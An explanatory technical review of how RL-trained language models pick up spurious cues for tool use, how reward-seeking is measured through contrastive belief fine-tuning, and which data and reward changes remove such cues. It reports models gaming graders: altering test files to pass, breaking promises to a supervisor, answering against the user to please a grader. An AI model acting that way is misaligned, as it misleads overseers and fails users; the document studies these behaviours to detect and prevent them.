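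Three runs with different search cues all produced the effect on both maths tests, so the main finding of Yang and colleagues doesn't depend on a single run. Because each run used only one seed, the size of the effect and the comparisons between cues are less certain. The web-index tag had four times the effect of the answer instruction on GSM8K but a slightly smaller effect than it on DeepMath, so it's unclear which of the two is stronger.

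### Whether competence makes a model more vulnerable

During training, accuracy on new factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on new maths problems stayed between about 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. They warn that more capable agents may therefore be more susceptible to such cues.

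The contrast may also arise because the search cues suggest searching more strongly than the code cues suggest running code. To test this, the researchers swapped the cues, putting code cues on the factual questions and search cues on the maths problems. Each cell in the table shows the range of cue effects, in points, across three cues and two test sets. The first results column shows the effect on searches, and the second shows the effect on Python calls.

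| | Cue on factual questions (accuracy rose) | Cue on maths problems (accuracy flat) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue matches the tool | +7.7 to +39.2 | −0.3 to +5.2 |
| Cue suggests the other tool | 0.0 to +3.5 | −1.2 to +2.2 |

The results for factual questions suggest that the cue's meaning matters, because the task and the tool are the same in both rows. Each of the three matching cues had a larger effect than any of the three mismatched ones, which would happen by chance one time in 20.

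A mismatched cue may still have some effect. After training with the notebook header on factual questions, the model searched on 5.3% of DeepMath problems with the header and 1.8% without it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to baseline variance, but with 500 questions the difference is 3.5 ± 2.3 points, and the model trained without cues searched less often with the header than without it.

The evidence for competence is weaker because the two columns also differ in the tool and the type of question. The researchers infer competence from accuracy, but a model can use Python reliably and still fail at difficult maths. They don't report how often the model used Python on maths problems.

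GRPO's update rule suggests a different explanation. GRPO updates the model using only differences in reward between rollouts for the same question, so the model can learn to associate a cue with a tool while it is still improving at using the tool, but not once every rollout is correct. If this is right, vulnerability depends on how much the model learns while the cue is present, and a model that was highly competent from the start could be safer.

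Yin and colleagues don't settle the question either, because reasoning and competence rose together in their experiment and it had no planted cue. Their model became better at calling tools and also invented more of them. A version trained without a reasoning step invented far fewer tools, at 41.4%, but also improved less at the task.

Three further experiments would separate the explanations:

1. **Make the maths task learnable.** Replace DeepMath with problems on which Python quickly raises accuracy, such as products of very large numbers, and add the code cues. If the model masters these problems and still ignores the cues, neither competence nor learning explains the original contrast.
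2. **Vary competence on the factual task.** Train a model without the tag, save copies after 0, 10, 20 and 30 steps, and then train every copy for the same number of further steps on tagged questions. If competence creates the vulnerability, later copies should show larger cue effects. If improvement during tagged training matters, copies with less left to learn should show smaller ones.
3. **Prevent learning on the factual task.** Keep the questions, the tag and the search tool, but return irrelevant pages. The cue effect should disappear on both accounts. If it remains, the pairing of tag and question type is enough.

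Each experiment needs several seeds and more than one model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), after the same training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 38% of coding problems and the newer Qwen3-8B on 17%.

### How strong the correlation has to be

A developer who finds a suspicious tag in her attribute table needs to know how strong a correlation must be to be dangerous. Yang and colleagues tested this by varying the share of cued questions that were factual. The odds ratios below assume that half of all training questions carried the cue.

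| Cued questions that were factual | Odds ratio | Effect on DeepMath searches (points) | Effect on GSM8K searches (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | 81 | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 16 | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 2.25 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 1 | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The developer's second dataset, in which "[short answer]" had an odds ratio of 81, corresponds to the 90% row. If her tag behaved like this cue, it would still matter a good deal.

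The apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is based on one run at each level. The two test sets don't provide independent confirmation because both were used on the same six trained models. Random variation alone would put the three largest effects in the top three rows only one time in 20, so stronger correlations probably do more harm. However, a gradual decline would also fit these results, without any threshold.

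The threshold could also differ for other cues or with longer training, since the study used only the answer instruction and all six runs lasted 30 steps. More training might strengthen a weak association, or it might give the model more chances to learn from the questions that contradict that association.

### A penalty for unnecessary calls

To remove the effect, Yang and colleagues changed the reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model would need each tool call to answer the question. The total reward was

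reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 for each unnecessary call

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, but four include an unnecessary search. The penalty gives those four a lower reward, so GRPO discourages the search. A penalty of 0.01 would work just as well in this group, for the same reason that a tiny bias in a reward model can have a large effect. The size of the penalty matters when a group contains both right and wrong answers. At 0.5 per call, a right answer with two unnecessary calls earns no more than a wrong answer with none.

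After training with the penalty, the models searched on at most 0.3% of maths problems, with or without the cue. Accuracy on GSM8K problems with a cue was about 92% to 93%, compared with 82% to 86% after training with the cue and no penalty. If a model made no searches on 500 problems, its true search rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

It isn't clear how the penalty had this effect, because the training data contained no maths problems with a search cue. The penalty could discourage searches on maths problems without the cue, but those were already rare. It could also discourage searches on cued factual questions that the judge rated as answerable from memory by a competent model. In that case, the model may have become less likely to search in general.

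Yang and colleagues report the penalty's results only for maths problems, where the ideal policy is never to search. A model that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good on these problems. Measuring the search rate and accuracy on factual questions would reveal whether this had happened. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that prompts meant to discourage unnecessary tool calls also suppressed necessary ones, and a penalty could do the same.

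The judge may also apply the wrong standard, since a small model may need to search for an answer that a large model can give from memory. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) instead measures whether the tool is needed by running the same model with and without it. This takes more compute, but it shows whether the tool helps the model that will use it.

### Cues that carry meaning

The counterfactual test shows that a string of text changes the model's behaviour, but responding to that text may be reasonable. "[REFERENCE]" suggests looking something up, and the answer instruction tells the model what to do. Eftekharizadeh partly avoided this problem by using a sentence that reported an expert's opinion rather than an instruction, although trusting an expert is not obviously a mistake either.

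The cues in *Spurious Tool Use* also had large effects on accuracy before any training, even though they may be irrelevant to which tool a question needs. Putting "[CODE]" in front of factual questions raised the original model's accuracy from 25.4% to 46.0%. On another set of factual questions, the web-index tag lowered it from 27.8% to 9.6%. Yang and colleagues don't explain these changes.

However, a cue can gain control even if it has no meaning. In *Of Chains and Gains*, models learned to rely on an arbitrary A or B label and an irrelevant repeated sentence when these cues predicted the ratings. The untrained model already responded to two cues that had more meaning, a description of the image's source and a numerical hint. Training with random cues nearly eliminated that response, while training with predictive cues strengthened it.

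To test whether the cue's meaning matters, the developer can train one copy of the model with "[short answer]" and another with an arbitrary string such as "[item 4471]" in the same places. If both copies learn to search when they see their string, the correlation is enough to teach the behaviour, even without a meaningful cue.

### Inputs that are merely unusual

Almost any odd addition to a prompt can disturb a model. When *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant information to maths word problems, the accuracy of one small Qwen model fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, even though nobody had trained the model to associate that information with anything.

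The developer tests each sum with "[short answer]", without it, and with a string of similar length that never appeared in training. If the unfamiliar string increases searches as much as the tag does, the model is reacting to strange input and not to a learned cue.

### Right answers that hide wrong decisions

A developer who measures only accuracy can miss the effect. With the web-index tag, the trained model searched about eight times as often on DeepMath problems, yet its accuracy changed by only 0.6 points. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives an example from customer-service tasks. In 128 of 140 runs with perfect outcome scores, Claude models broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

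Counting only tool calls can miss changes in the model's answers. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without an unnecessary tool available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 99.4% of the questions without the tool and 23.4% with it, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. A test that recorded only calls would have missed most of these failures, so the log for each pair should include the answer as well as the call.

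## Telling a cue-driven habit from pursuit of the grader's approval

A counterfactual test can show that the tag "[short answer]" makes a model search, but not why. Training may have tied the tag directly to searching. Or the model may have learned to work out what the grader rewards, and may treat the tag as a sign that the grader rewards searches. In both cases, the model searches when a sum has the tag and uses the calculator when the same sum doesn't.

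The remedy depends on why the model responds to the tag. A fixed habit persists whatever the model has learned about the grader, but training on questions where the tag no longer predicts success can weaken it. A model that pursues the grader's approval can earn full reward on those questions too, so training may never penalise that tendency. To tell the two apart, the developer has to change what the model expects the grader to reward and see whether its behaviour changes.

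### What counts as reward-seeking

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for safety, call the pursuit of the grader's approval "reward-seeking" (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). They define a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that the model has absorbed and acts on, not a conscious conviction.

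In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, and the prompt contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

A model that earns high reward isn't necessarily seeking it. A program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no awareness of being graded. A language model could similarly learn to mark every difficult software test as "skip" without reasoning about what the grader will reward.

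A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it is pursuing the grader's approval. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), examines checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Two of them wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about the grader.

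### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues change the belief by fine-tuning the model on invented documents. Their main example is a choice of style in the programming language Python, where a program can build a list with a loop over several lines or with a one-line "list comprehension". The test runs as follows:

1. Choose an authority to set against the grader, such as the model's users or OpenAI's leadership.
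2. Have a language model write thousands of news articles, memos and papers from a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and the other authority prefers loops.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents.
4. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning any preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

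The documents describe what the authorities prefer but never how AI models behave, because the copies might otherwise just imitate the behaviour described. Each copy of the open models saw about 4,600 documents per authority, and the researchers matched the total length of the documents for each side.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is the feature (comprehensions), ¬f is its opposite (loops), G is the grader and D is the other authority. The first term is how often f appears in the output of the copy trained on documents where the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers ¬f. The second term is the same rate for the other copy. If both copies use comprehensions 70% of the time, the gap is 0, however strong the habit is.

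The researchers convert rates to log-odds before averaging over features, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. A 9-point rise from 45% to 54% is a change of 0.36 in log-odds, whereas a 9-point rise from 90% to 99% is a change of 2.40.

### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose the developer used documents to tell the model only that the grader rewards comprehensions, and the model began to write more of them. It might be pursuing the grader's approval, but it might also have inferred that users like comprehensions and be trying to serve them. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. The documents could also have made comprehensions more prominent without changing what the model pursues.

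Belief transfer spoiled their first experiments. They trained each model to please one authority, then gave it documents about the preferences of either that authority or a different one. The models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that an invented EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions.

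Researchers can test whether a model is trying to please the grader or another authority, such as users, by giving the two conflicting preferences. If the documents say that the grader prefers comprehensions and users want loops, a switch to comprehensions can't be an attempt to please users, provided the model takes both preferences into account.

### Three models, two tests

The table applies both tests to three invented models. In copy A, the documents say that the grader rewards a search on every tagged question and that users want the calculator for sums. In copy B, the documents swap the two preferences.

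| Measurement | Fixed habit | Approval-seeking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches on tagged sums, before the documents | 60% | 60% | 2% |
| Searches on the same sums without the tag | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Cue effect (points) | +58 | +58 | 0 |
| Searches on tagged sums, copy A | 60% | 85% | 2% |
| Searches on tagged sums, copy B | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Grader gap (points) | 0 | +75 | −68 |

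The cue test identifies the model with the intended behaviour, and the grader gap separates the other two, which the cue test can't tell apart. The gap is negative for the intended model because that model does what users want, even when they want something odd. A model that instead ignored everyone's preferences and always used the right tool for the sum would have a gap of 0, and only the cue test would distinguish it from a model with a fixed habit.

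Real models can also do both. A gap of 30 points might come from a model that pursues the grader's approval on some tasks and follows cue-driven habits on the rest.

A gap of 0 could also mean that the documents had no effect. On one set of tasks, Kimi K2.5 almost never used a certain style of error handling, whichever authority preferred it. Only about 1% of its reasoning on those tasks mentioned the preferences from the documents. Before concluding that the model has a fixed habit, the developer should ask both copies what the grader prefers, check whether that information comes up during the tasks, and confirm that the same documents can change the behavior of a model known to seek approval.

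### Checks on models with a known aim

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap for each copy favoured the authority it was trained to please. For the copy trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 points.

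On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers explain that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and that this model had learned its aim least reliably. They also show that its training moved the gap towards users on all four sets. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that a change in the gap is more informative than the sign of a single measurement.

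The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. They had learned to alter the tests that checked their work. The figures are the average gap in favour of the grader, in points, for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Before training to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

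The documents never mentioned the models' tricks, so a habit of altering test files can't by itself explain why the models' choice between loops and comprehensions changed. Redwood had also reported stronger reward-seeking in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi, which fits gpt-oss-120b's larger rise. But nobody knows how much either model was seeking approval, so these results support the method but don't show how much approval-seeking a given rise indicates.

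### The growth of the gap in o3's training

The main result comes from four checkpoints of a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. Højmark and colleagues used three features of code: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to compare every pair among four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law). They then measured these features in the code the copies wrote on 14 sets of tasks.

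On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If the model had only become more obedient to whatever authority the documents describe, this pattern would not have appeared.

The gap between grader and users clearly grew on short Python tasks, but on a set that combined code with ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that it had grown was only 17%.

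These probabilities account for the limited number of test samples but not for variation between fine-tuning runs. The researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. But any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so that range understates the variation. All four checkpoints come from a single o3 run, and another run might show a different trend.

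Another experiment tested honesty instead of code style. To get permission to work on a programming task, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
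| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise close to 87% of the time. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The gap also grew on a second test, which involved falsified reports.

### Rival explanations for the growth

Højmark and colleagues consider several other reasons why the gap might have grown:

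- **Longer reasoning.** Later checkpoints might reason for longer and so have more chances to recall the documents. But the late checkpoint still had the larger gap among answers with reasoning of similar length.
- **Better recall.** When asked directly, all four checkpoints knew the grader's preferences, but later ones mentioned the documents more often during tasks. The average gap still grew when the researchers kept only answers that recalled the preferences correctly. This is weak evidence, since on the ten added sets of tasks the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers.
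- **The choice of scale.** The growth also appeared in plain percentage points.
- **Less believable documents.** The late checkpoint might have found the documents about users and leadership harder to believe. It rated documents about every authority slightly less realistic than the early one did, with no clear disadvantage for any of them. The researchers call this weak evidence, because such ratings may not show what a model absorbs in fine-tuning.
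- **Closeness to programming.** A grader may simply be more closely associated with code than users or executives are. The researchers propose setting the grader against Python's official style guide but have not done so.

Another of their findings raises a problem that these replies don't fully resolve. On the four original sets of tasks, the o3 checkpoints' reasoning almost never mentioned what users, leadership or EU law preferred, and the preferences from the documents that it did mention were nearly always the grader's. If the model considers only the grader's preference, it may not be choosing between two authorities, and belief transfer is again a possible explanation. Thinking mostly about the grader may itself be a sign of reward-seeking, but it differs from knowingly putting the grader above users.

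The result was also different when the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, which takes less compute than fine-tuning the model. Both the early and the late checkpoint favoured the grader, but the margin did not grow from the early checkpoint to the late one, and in many comparisons it shrank.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that models treat such a prompt as a test, and they found that the late checkpoint was generally worse at following instructions in the prompt. Both points are plausible, but they reject the prompt-based test partly because it doesn't show the growth they expected, so the disagreement remains a reason for caution.

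### Whether fine-tuning changes what it measures

The method assumes that the documents change the intended belief and little else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* casts doubt on this assumption. Højmark and colleagues did not compare their models on a broad range of unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning.

The researchers' own checks show that fine-tuning on the documents had some side effects. The three models trained to please an authority chose that authority's option in 67–72% of cases before this fine-tuning and in 37–46% afterwards, though still far more often than any other authority's. After fine-tuning, the gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to cheat edited test files in only 2% of attempts, no more than the unmodified model. But in 39% of attempts it still passed a test that no honest program could pass, compared with 16% for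 the unmodified model, so some of its tendency to cheat had survived.

*Shallow Beliefs* gives another reason to trust some beliefs more than others. In that study, fine-tuning on documents could add new associations predictably, but had unpredictable effects when it had to override existing ones. Documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable made models describe it favourably, but the models still became broadly misaligned when they later learned to hack.

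The association between a grader and a preference in quotation marks is probably new to the model. A model is more likely to already have associations about whether its developers want honesty, so the promise experiment may be less reliable than the experiments on code style.

### Criticism and replication

No independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026. The team has released its documents, so others could repeat the tests on open models, but only OpenAI can give them access to the o3 checkpoints.

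A reader commenting on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* objected that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and that such training might have given the leadership's wishes more weight. The reader also found it odd for company leaders to have a policy on quotation marks. Both objections limit how far the o3 results apply to released models. But the same reader pointed out that gpt-oss-120b had received safety training and still tended to favour the grader's wishes. Replying to another comment, one of the researchers said that fake documents might not work on more capable models, which could be better at recognising false information.

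The comments also quote evidence from Anthropic, which changed the internal states of one of its models to weaken its representation of being graded. This reduced several habits that the company thinks its graders encourage, mostly in style and presentation, and lowered the model's reward. Changes to the training environment also altered some coding habits but had at most a modest effect on grader awareness. Some stylistic habits may therefore depend only partly on approval-seeking.

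An earlier essay, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, argues that researchers have defined reward-seeking too carelessly and overlooked similar motivations that are at least as plausible. The grader gap can't settle this, because it measures whether a belief about the grader changes behaviour, not what the model ultimately pursues.

It is also unknown whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to correct. Højmark and colleagues expect that it may, but *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a later post by members of the team, lists that question first.

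## Changing the data and the reward so that the cue no longer predicts success

If a developer finds that the tag "[short answer]" makes her model search, she can start a new training run in which the tag no longer predicts success. She can change the tasks, the reward, or the rule that turns rewards into updates. The table compares these options.

| Change | What she must know about the cue | Main cost | How it can fail |
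|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue from the tasks | Its exact form | Very little | Users' questions may still contain it |
| Randomise the cue | Its exact form | Very little | The model may use a variant or a combination of cues |
| Add cases where the cue points the wrong way | How to recognise it | New questions | The new questions may share a cue of their own |
| Give more weight to rare or difficult cases | Which cases break the pattern, at least in a small sample | Some average accuracy | There may be no such cases |
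| Train the reward model to ignore surface features | Nothing specific | Extra training | Some irrelevant features depend on the prompt |
| Subtract a baseline in the update | Nothing | Almost none | It only weakens cues that the model's own behaviour creates |
| Reward individual decisions | Which decision it affects | A judgement for every decision | The judge may have accidental preferences |

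### Balancing the cue

The easiest remedy is to delete the tag from every question. That is enough if the tag came from an export script and will never appear again. If users might type the tag, assigning it at random is safer, because the model then sees it in training but it doesn't predict success. In *Of Chains and Gains*, the study of image-quality ratings, training with random cues nearly eliminated a response that the model had shown before training.

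Suppose the developer starts from her second dataset, in which 90% of the tagged questions were factual. She can bring that share down to 50% in three ways:

| Method | Tagged factual | Tagged sums | Untagged factual | Untagged sums | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | None |
| Move tags | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 400 edits |
| Add questions | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 800 new questions |
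| Drop questions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 800 questions lost |

Moving tags is easiest, but it only works if she can cut and paste the cue. She can't move a question's length or topic, so for those she has to find new questions or discard existing ones. If N questions have the cue and a share p of them need the associated tool, she has to add N(2p − 1) questions that have the cue and need the other tool. Here, that is 500 × 0.8 = 400 tagged sums.

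She also needs 400 untagged factual questions. Without them, half of the tagged questions would be sums, but only 10% of the untagged questions would be factual, so the odds ratio would still be 9 and a missing tag would still predict the calculator.

She could settle for less than perfect balance. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a cue had little or no effect when 70% or fewer of the cued questions were factual. To reach 70%, she would need 143 new questions of each kind instead of 400. But that threshold comes from only one training run per level, so full balance is safer.

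The new questions can introduce another spurious cue. If all 400 tagged sums come from one textbook, the model can learn to use the calculator only when it sees the tag together with that textbook's phrasing, and still search on other tagged sums. Balancing every combination of cues and tools soon becomes impossible, because ten yes-or-no cues and two tools make 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, more than her 1,000 questions.

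The benefit of a cleaner dataset to a language model is hard to predict. Shuieh and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples followed a spurious pattern, such as correct answers containing an irrelevant date. They used SFT, DPO and KTO, another preference-based method. Accuracy was often lower with 90%, but in some maths settings it stayed about the same or rose. DPO and KTO did better than SFT on maths, but SFT did better on most questions about a document, often scoring 40–48% against 30–34% for the other two.

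These figures measure accuracy on broader test questions, not how much an answer changes when only the cue changes.

### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Researchers who study classifiers have long worked with datasets they couldn't easily balance. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the training examples into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. In the paper's Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

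Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The sum covers the n_g examples in group g, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and scales each example's update by the weight of its group.

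Suppose one model relies on the tag and has a loss of 0.1 on the 900 questions that fit the pattern and 1.5 on the 100 that don't. Another model has a loss of 0.3 on all of them. Ordinary training favours the model that relies on the tag, because its average loss is 0.24 and the other model's is 0.3. Group DRO favours the other model, because its loss on its worst group is 0.3, compared with 1.5 for the model that relies on the tag.

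Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a first model's mistakes:

1. Train an ordinary model for a short time.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set E.
3. Train a new model that counts those examples λ times:

minimise over θ: λ · Σ loss (examples in E) + Σ loss (all other examples)

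The method relies on the fact that a briefly trained model tends to learn an easy cue first, so its mistakes are concentrated among the pictures where that cue is misleading. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training pictures but 19.1% of the ones the model got wrong.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. In MNLI, the cue is negation.

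| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 72.6% | 77.7% |

The figures for Just Train Twice come from the later study, whose ordinary model scored 9 points higher on Waterbirds and about the same on the other two. The gains can come with lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds, group DRO reduced it from 97.0% to 93.5%.

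Equal sampling failed on MNLI, apparently because training then overemphasised the rare group. Large networks can also memorise the rare examples, as Nguyen (2022) points out in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. When Sagawa and colleagues let their CelebA models fit the training data perfectly, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Every group had almost no training loss, so group DRO had little left to correct. It helped only with early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters.

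Just Train Twice still requires some group labels to choose λ and the length of the first stage. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, the method scored 40.6% on the worst CelebA group, below ordinary training. A small labelled sample may be enough, though. With 119 labelled pictures, the method scored 86.9% on the worst Waterbirds group.

*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) mentions earlier work in which just balancing the labels also helped. That wouldn't help the developer, who already has as many factual questions as sums. No weighting can fix her first dataset either, because the tag was on every factual question and on no sum, so there are no examples that break the pattern to give more weight to.

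*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts group DRO to GRPO. The method sorts maths prompts by how often the model currently solves them and gives more weight to groups with persistently high losses. In three Qwen3 models, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 9–13% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary GRPO.

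The experiment's groups reflect difficulty, so it doesn't show whether the method removes cues. A developer could define groups by tag and question type instead, but with GRPO, weighting helps only while the model still sometimes succeeds. If the model searches on a tagged sum in all eight rollouts and gets it wrong every time, every advantage is 0 regardless of the weight.

### Reward models that ignore surface features

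When the fault lies in the reward model, the developer has to change how it scores answers. Mechanistic reward shaping removes a bias that the developer has already identified, and two methods from 2026 try to remove biases without that step.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use the fact that a relevant answer usually reveals what the question was, while padding and flattery could accompany any question. Their method works as follows:

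1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models. The four answers share a topic but differ in style.
2. Convert each answer into a short list of active features, using a network called a sparse autoencoder.
3. Train a decoder to predict the prompt's hidden state from the answer's features.
4. Measure the decoder's squared error s for each answer. A low error means that the answer reflects the prompt well.
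5. Train the reward model with the difference in errors added to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ((r_chosen − r_rejected) + k · (s_chosen − s_rejected))

The constant k sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. Ordinary training makes an update proportional to 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. If the chosen answer also reflects the prompt better and the added term is −0.5, the update grows to 1 − σ(0.5) = 0.38. If it reflects the prompt worse and the term is +0.5, the update shrinks to 1 − σ(1.5) = 0.18, so choices that may have been due to padding have less influence.

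In 87.7% of 300 tests, the decoder's error was lower for an original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite. Its error did not distinguish chosen from rejected answers (48.7%), so the decoder can only supplement the preference data.

The new method raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 83.22% to 86.83% on RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences. RRM, the older approach that alters the training data, achieved much of the same gain, reaching 85.93%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored higher than the new method, 75.51% against 74.54%, even though Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to a type of reward model it wasn't designed for.

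The larger model became much less sensitive to length. The ordinary reward model's preferences between longer and shorter rewrites of the same answer split about 75 to 25, while the new model's split 52 to 48. But when the reward models picked the best of eight answers, the win rate against GPT-4 was 40.99% with either one. The length-corrected win rate rose only from 48.31% to 49.94% with the new model.

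Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.73% to 88.24%. A refusal may contain little information about the question, so the method can wrongly treat it as an irrelevant answer. Lu and colleagues switch the correction off in the most extreme 7% of pairs. The method also assumes that irrelevant features are independent of the prompt. An answer that repeats the user's question would be easy to match to it, so the correction could encourage such repetition. RewardExplainer had identified this as a suspected bias in another reward model.

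*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes a method called CausalRM, which splits the hidden state h instead:

1. An encoder turns h into two parts, one meant for the reasons behind people's preferences and the other for irrelevant features.
2. The reward head calculates the score from the first part only. A penalty limits how much information that part can carry.
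3. A second head, the adversary, tries to predict people's choices from the irrelevant part. Training changes the encoder so that the adversary fails.
4. A decoder has to reconstruct h from both parts together, so the encoder can't succeed by discarding information.

This procedure does not identify which features are spurious. If people chose longer answers in the training data, length helps to predict their choices, so the adversary pushes the encoder to move length out of the irrelevant part. Only the limit on information then discourages the reward head from using length.

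The method nevertheless did well in a test with a planted cue. The researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. The phrase therefore appeared only in the chosen answer in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and only in the rejected answer in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A reward model with no other information would give the phrase a bonus of ln(64 / 4) = 2.8 points. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in both kinds of answers.

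| Reward model | Accuracy without the planted cue | Accuracy with it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

InfoRM also limits the information that reaches the score but has no adversary, which suggests that the limit provides most of the protection.

A reward model that does well on a planted-phrase test can still give poor results when used for training. After PPO training on maths with InfoRM, accuracy on familiar types of problems fell from 66.9% to 48.0%. It rose to 74.0% with CausalRM and to 67.8% with the ordinary reward model.

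### How a baseline weakens habits

Some cues arise because the model keeps following the same course of action (policy confounding), so a balanced dataset doesn't rule them out. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) argues that the advantage, a common part of the update rule, already weakens such cues.

Let Q(s, a) be the reward that the agent can expect after action a in situation s. Suppose the agent has come to rely on a summary of the situation, such as its location. The baseline V is the average Q over everything the agent does in situations with that summary. If the pair (s, a) makes up a share P of those cases, and Q̃ is the average for all the others, then

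V = P · Q + (1 − P) · Q̃

A = Q − V = (1 − P) · (Q − Q̃)

The factor 1 − P shrinks the advantage of whatever the agent does most often, and leaves rare cases at nearly full strength.

Suau illustrates this with the corridor in which an agent must fetch a key before opening a door. The table describes the last cell before the door, for an agent that makes the best move 50% or 90% of the time.

| | Best move 50% of the time | Best move 90% of the time |
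|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent has the key | 83.2% | 99.9% |
| Q of moving to the door, with / without the key | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Advantage of moving to the door with the key | +0.305 | +0.006 |
| Advantage of moving to the door without the key | −0.695 | −0.994 |

An agent trained on Q gets the same strong push towards the door every time it arrives with the key, and no push away when it arrives without the key, so it can learn to ignore the key and go by location. An agent trained on the advantage learns early on that moving to the door without the key is a mistake, and later gets almost no push from routine successes.

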